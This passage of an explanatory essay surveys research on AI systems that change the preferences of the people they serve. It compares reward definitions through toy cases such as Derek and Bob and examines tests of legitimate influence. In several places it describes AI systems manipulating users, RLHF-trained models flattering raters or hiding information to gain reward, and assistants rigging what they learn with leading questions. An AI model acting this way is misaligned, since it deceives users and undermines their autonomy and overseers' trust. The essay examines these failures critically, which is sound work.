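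Real-time reward works like the Unchanging Utility Solution, and it can favour changing someone even when none of their selves wants this. In another of the paper's examples, a person assigns a reward of 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Once influenced, they assign 25 to being left alone and 20 to more influence. Both selves prefer to be left alone at every step. But over five steps, leaving the person alone each time scores 25, while influencing them four times and then stopping scores 0 + 3 × 20 + 25 = 85.

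On Bykvist's view, emigrating is similarly better for the dissident, although both her possible selves would prefer her to stay. Carroll and colleagues think a system should respect the person's autonomy when all her selves agree. Both views could be right, since a life can be better for someone even if no one else is entitled to push her into it.

Final reward gives the system even more freedom to influence a person, because it counts only the preferences of their last self. Initial reward can lock a person into their old preferences. A therapy chatbot that used it might keep encouraging a man's unhealthy patterns of thought because he endorsed them when he signed up. Derek's case is more surprising, because serving his initial preferences changes them. The system has to keep encouraging him to write poems, although as a poet he would give −10 to every step.

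Natural shifts reward lets people outgrow their old views at the rate they would have without the system. But it rules out helping them do better than that, and it doesn't help Derek, who would have kept his ambition if left alone. Constrained real-time reward goes further by forbidding any policy that alters how the person's preferences develop. In most of the paper's examples, the only policy this allows is to do nothing.

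Myopic reward is meant to remove the incentive to change people by making the system ignore future reward. But influencing people can also increase immediate reward. A sensational headline may please a reader more than the news would, and leave them disillusioned with everything the system recommends afterwards. A system that optimizes for longer-term reward would count this loss, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

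Longer horizons bring other risks, because they give a system time to influence a person slowly and to make up for any reward lost in the process. Carroll and colleagues consider simple cases where one action permanently changes a person's preferences. They prove that if the average real-time reward per step would be higher after the change than it could ever be without it, then over a long enough horizon the best policy is always to make the change.

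Privileged reward covers proposals to serve what a person would want if fully informed. Someone has to choose which preferences are correct, and even a good choice can have odd results. For example, if Derek's ambition is the correct preference, the system should turn him into someone who no longer has it.

ParetoUD, in which UD stands for unambiguous desirability, allows a policy only if every self the person could become rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the allowed policies, the system must choose one to which no alternative is better for some self without being worse for another. This works for Taylor, who is stuck between becoming a cook and a teacher. The cook and the teacher would disagree about which career is better, but all of Taylor's selves think being stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either one. Bob's ordinary self objects to any exposure to conspiracy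 theories, so the only policy allowed is doing nothing.

### What the eight failures establish

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each definition either permits unwanted influence or is too cautious to be useful. One bad result, even in a toy example, shows that a definition can fail. But deciding that a result is bad takes a moral judgement, as they acknowledge. Some readers will think Derek's assistant is right to encourage him, since he wanted to be a poet even if it meant losing his happiness. Even if those readers are right, the initial reward definition still fails for Bob the believer, and the natural shifts and myopic reward definitions still fail for the reader of sensational headlines.

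The list also leaves out Pettigrew's weighted average. If we give half the weight to Bob's initial preferences and half to the preferences he has at each moment, always showing him conspiracy theories scores (−500 + 300) ÷ 2 = −100 over five steps, while never showing them scores 50. Always showing them scores −100 however long the series is, so it is never the better option. If his initial preferences had less than 0.45 of the weight, though, it would be the better option in a long enough series.

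Another example makes it doubtful that any such formula is enough. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which would give her energy. While tired, she gives −100 to a nudge and 10 to being left alone. Once energised, she gives 100 to a nudge and −100 to being left alone, even for times when she is tired. Bob's numbers are the same, so a formula that uses only the numbers must either convert Bob and nudge Diana or do neither. The equal average protects Bob, so it also leaves Diana alone.

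Anyone who thinks the trainer should nudge Diana but nobody should turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist has to use information that isn't in the numbers. This argument is stronger than the survey of eight definitions because it also applies to formulas nobody has proposed yet.

But it doesn't show that the two cases are impossible to tell apart. The model's cognitive states mix beliefs with values, because current methods for learning what people want cannot separate them reliably. Bob's new enthusiasm presumably rests on false beliefs, while Diana can enjoy a run without believing anything false. Carroll and colleagues mention that one could score each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. That would probably protect Bob without stopping the trainer. They expect such distinctions to be very hard to build into a real system, which is a practical objection. They are also cautiously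 optimistic, since people manage to help one another acceptably without any general theory of how to serve someone whose preferences change.

### What common training methods reward

Carroll and colleagues argue that even when nobody deliberately chooses one of these definitions, common training methods already come close to one or another, because people give their feedback at a particular time and in a particular state of mind.

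Some systems that recommend posts or videos learn to maximise a user's total clicks or viewing time over a long period. Each click reflects what the user wanted at that moment, so this objective is close to real-time reward. If developers instead learn someone's preferences once and then train a system to satisfy them over many later conversations, the objective is close to initial reward.

Developers usually train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare a model's answers and developers train the model to produce the kind the raters prefer. The definition this resembles depends on what counts as a step. If each word is a step, the rater judges the whole answer after reading it, as in final reward. The model can then increase its reward by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information. If each complete answer is a step, training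 usually rewards only the next answer, as in myopic reward.

Most recommender systems in use also look only one step ahead, but such a system can still acquire a long-range planner's incentives to influence people. Suppose a system picks each video by predicting how long the user will stay on the site afterwards, and its owners keep retraining it on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, if its predictions become accurate enough, the system will approach the policy that a long-range planner would choose.

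These comparisons require generous assumptions, such as that the system has enough information to work out the user's state of mind, and that different people's preferences change in the same way. Without these assumptions, the system learns from a mixture of different people in different moods, and Carroll and colleagues see no reason to expect that mixture to strike the right balance by accident. The people who rate a chatbot's answers are also often not the people who will use it, so training may reward the system for influencing the raters rather than the users.

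### Removing the reason to steer

Armstrong has worked on a narrower safeguard for systems that learn their goals while acting. He calls such a learning process riggable if the system can push what it learns in a direction of its choice.

Suppose an assistant assigns equal probability to its user wanting cooking lessons or takeaways. Its expected score is 4 if it learns she wants lessons and 10 if it learns she wants takeaways, because takeaways are easier to provide. A neutral question gives an expected score of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 10 = 7. A leading question that makes her 90% likely to answer "takeaways" gives 0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 10 = 9.4, so maximising the expected score favours the leading question.

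The remedy is to make what the system learns depend only on facts that its actions can't affect, such as what the user would have said to a neutral question before the system did anything. The system would then gain nothing by asking a leading question, because the answer would be poor evidence about those facts. It can still expect to become better informed, but it can't expect its estimate to move in any particular direction. Van Fraassen's Reflection Principle is a similar requirement for a person's beliefs.

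This removes the incentive to rig the answer, but it doesn't stop the system from changing the person. Derek's initial preferences are fixed before his assistant acts, so the assistant could fully meet Armstrong's condition and would still push him into a life he disliked. Carroll and colleagues add that a system can change people as a side effect, without gaining anything from the change. They therefore say a system has an incentive to influence someone whenever every optimal policy would change how that person's preferences develop.

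Armstrong, by contrast, suggested that an AI might subtly steer people towards a safe synthesis. The commenter who wanted the system to let people revise the function thought they might instead learn over time that changing it on a whim served them badly.

Steering people would also destroy evidence about whether the synthesis left anything out. A person's reaction to it is one of the few ways to find out, and we learn very little from their agreement once the system has steered them into accepting it.

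### When influence is legitimate

Forbidding all influence on preferences would rule out teachers and therapists, whose job is partly to change people. A music tutor may lead a pupil who likes only chart hits to love Bach, and a video feed may lead a user who came for documentaries to want only short, frantic clips. Neither the pupil nor the user asked for a new taste, but most of us approve of the tutor and are uneasy about the feed.

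One test is whether the person approves afterwards. L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein proposed in 2019 that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off by their own judgment afterwards. The tutor passes this test, but the feed may pass too, because it satisfies the user's new tastes all day. As Carroll and colleagues explain, Pettigrew replied in 2022 that the test can mislead when the nudge manipulates people's preferences, and that people should approve both before and after. This stricter test excludes the feed if the user would have objected at the start, but it also excludes the tutor if the pupil's parents had to make him go to his first lesson.

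Pettigrew's version is a little more lenient than this suggests, because it uses utilities that already give some weight to a person's other selves. The reluctant pupil might approve if he gave enough weight to the adult who would enjoy Bach. ParetoUD, which Carroll and colleagues describe as a generalisation of Pettigrew's test, makes no such allowance because it uses each self's own preferences.

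Nora Ammann's work on value change helps explain why earlier preferences can't settle everything. Ammann (2023, *1. Premise one*) argues that people with limited minds regularly meet situations they have never considered. They can't already have a view about these situations, and can form one only by changing their values. For example, a pupil who has never heard a fugue may have no earlier preference about fugues for a tutor to respect.

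Ammann distinguishes replacing a value, adding one, and refining one. An example of refinement is someone who thinks honesty means not saying false things and comes to think it also forbids misleading people with true statements. She counts this as a real change because the person could have refined the value differently, perhaps by deciding that white lies were acceptable. A system that helps someone clarify their values may therefore be choosing among several reasonable results, even if it seems only to bring out what was already there.

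The tutor adds a taste, since the pupil can still enjoy chart hits, while the feed replaces an existing taste. But this can't be the only difference between the two cases, because replacing a value is often fine. In one of Ammann's examples, a woman stops eating meat because she has changed her mind about the moral importance of animals.

Ammann also draws on the philosopher Agnes Callard's account of aspiration, in which someone works towards a value they only partly grasp so far. A person might study music because they suspect there is something in Bach that they can't yet hear. This suggests a test of whether people are guiding the change themselves. An adult who hires a tutor for this reason is clearly guiding it, and someone who keeps scrolling past bedtime probably isn't. The reluctant pupil isn't guiding it either, at least at first, so the test works better for adults than for children.

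Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue instead that an AI system should follow standards appropriate to its social role, negotiated by the people it affects. This fits the tutor well. Widening a pupil's taste is part of teaching music, and pupils, parents and teachers already share some idea of what a tutor may do. The feed's role is less clear. If it is there to entertain, changing the user's taste might be no worse than what a pop station does, but if it is more like a library, it should help people find what they came for. The people negotiating would have to settle this first, and the feed's owners would have a strong interest in the result.

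*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) takes up the model of changing rewards and argues that the thing to govern is how people form their preferences. It objects that ParetoUD would often recommend doing nothing, because doing nothing always passes ParetoUD's test. This is a fair practical worry, but ParetoUD does require the system to act when some action is better for one self and no worse for the others, as in Taylor's case.

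Kanwal and Tran would have a system improve the person's well-being, as far as it can estimate this, within five constraints:

- Inner coherence limits the conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and deeper values.
- Reflective endorsement limits how much the person, looking back at the end, would wish things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence limits how far the person's preferences move from where they would otherwise have been.
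- Epistemic integrity forbids increasing, on average, the factual errors that shape the person's preferences.
- Empowerment under uncertainty favours keeping the person's options open when the system is unsure what they want.

Epistemic integrity should protect Bob, but it doesn't distinguish the tutor from the feed, since neither has to tell anyone anything false. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness as final reward, because a user may have no regrets once the feed has thoroughly changed him. Inner coherence could even favour the feed. If a user wants to watch documentaries but keeps watching clips, the feed can resolve the conflict by making him stop caring about documentaries.

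Bounded influence looks more promising, because it compares the person with a baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that the baseline for an AI tutor might be a human tutor, so the AI would be allowed to make a pupil love Bach about as much as a human teacher would have. A feed has several possible baselines. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers have compared recommender systems with posts in reverse chronological order, with random recommendations and with no platform. The same feed might stay within the limit with one baseline and exceed it with another.

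The proposed formula is also flawed because any lasting change in preferences, however gradual or welcome, would eventually exceed its limit. At each step it measures the gap between the person's expected preferences with the system and without it, and the total of these gaps must stay within a budget. Suppose the baseline is having no tutor, and a pupil's interest in Bach rises above it by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points over four weeks, for a total of 10. If the budget is 10 and the lessons then stop, but the pupil keeps his new interest, the fifth week adds another 4 and exceeds the budget. Kanwal and Tran present their framework as a starting point and leave the budget, the baseline and the measure of distance open, so a better formula could fit their approach.

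Empowerment comes closest to explaining why the two cases seem different. The pupil can now enjoy more music, while a user who can no longer sit through a documentary has lost an ability. But a pupil who comes to love the piano and practises five hours a day will also give up other things, and someone has to judge whether the options he gains are worth more than those he loses. For a child, that is usually a parent or teacher. An adult can judge for himself, provided he knows that the system is changing his tastes and can stop using it.
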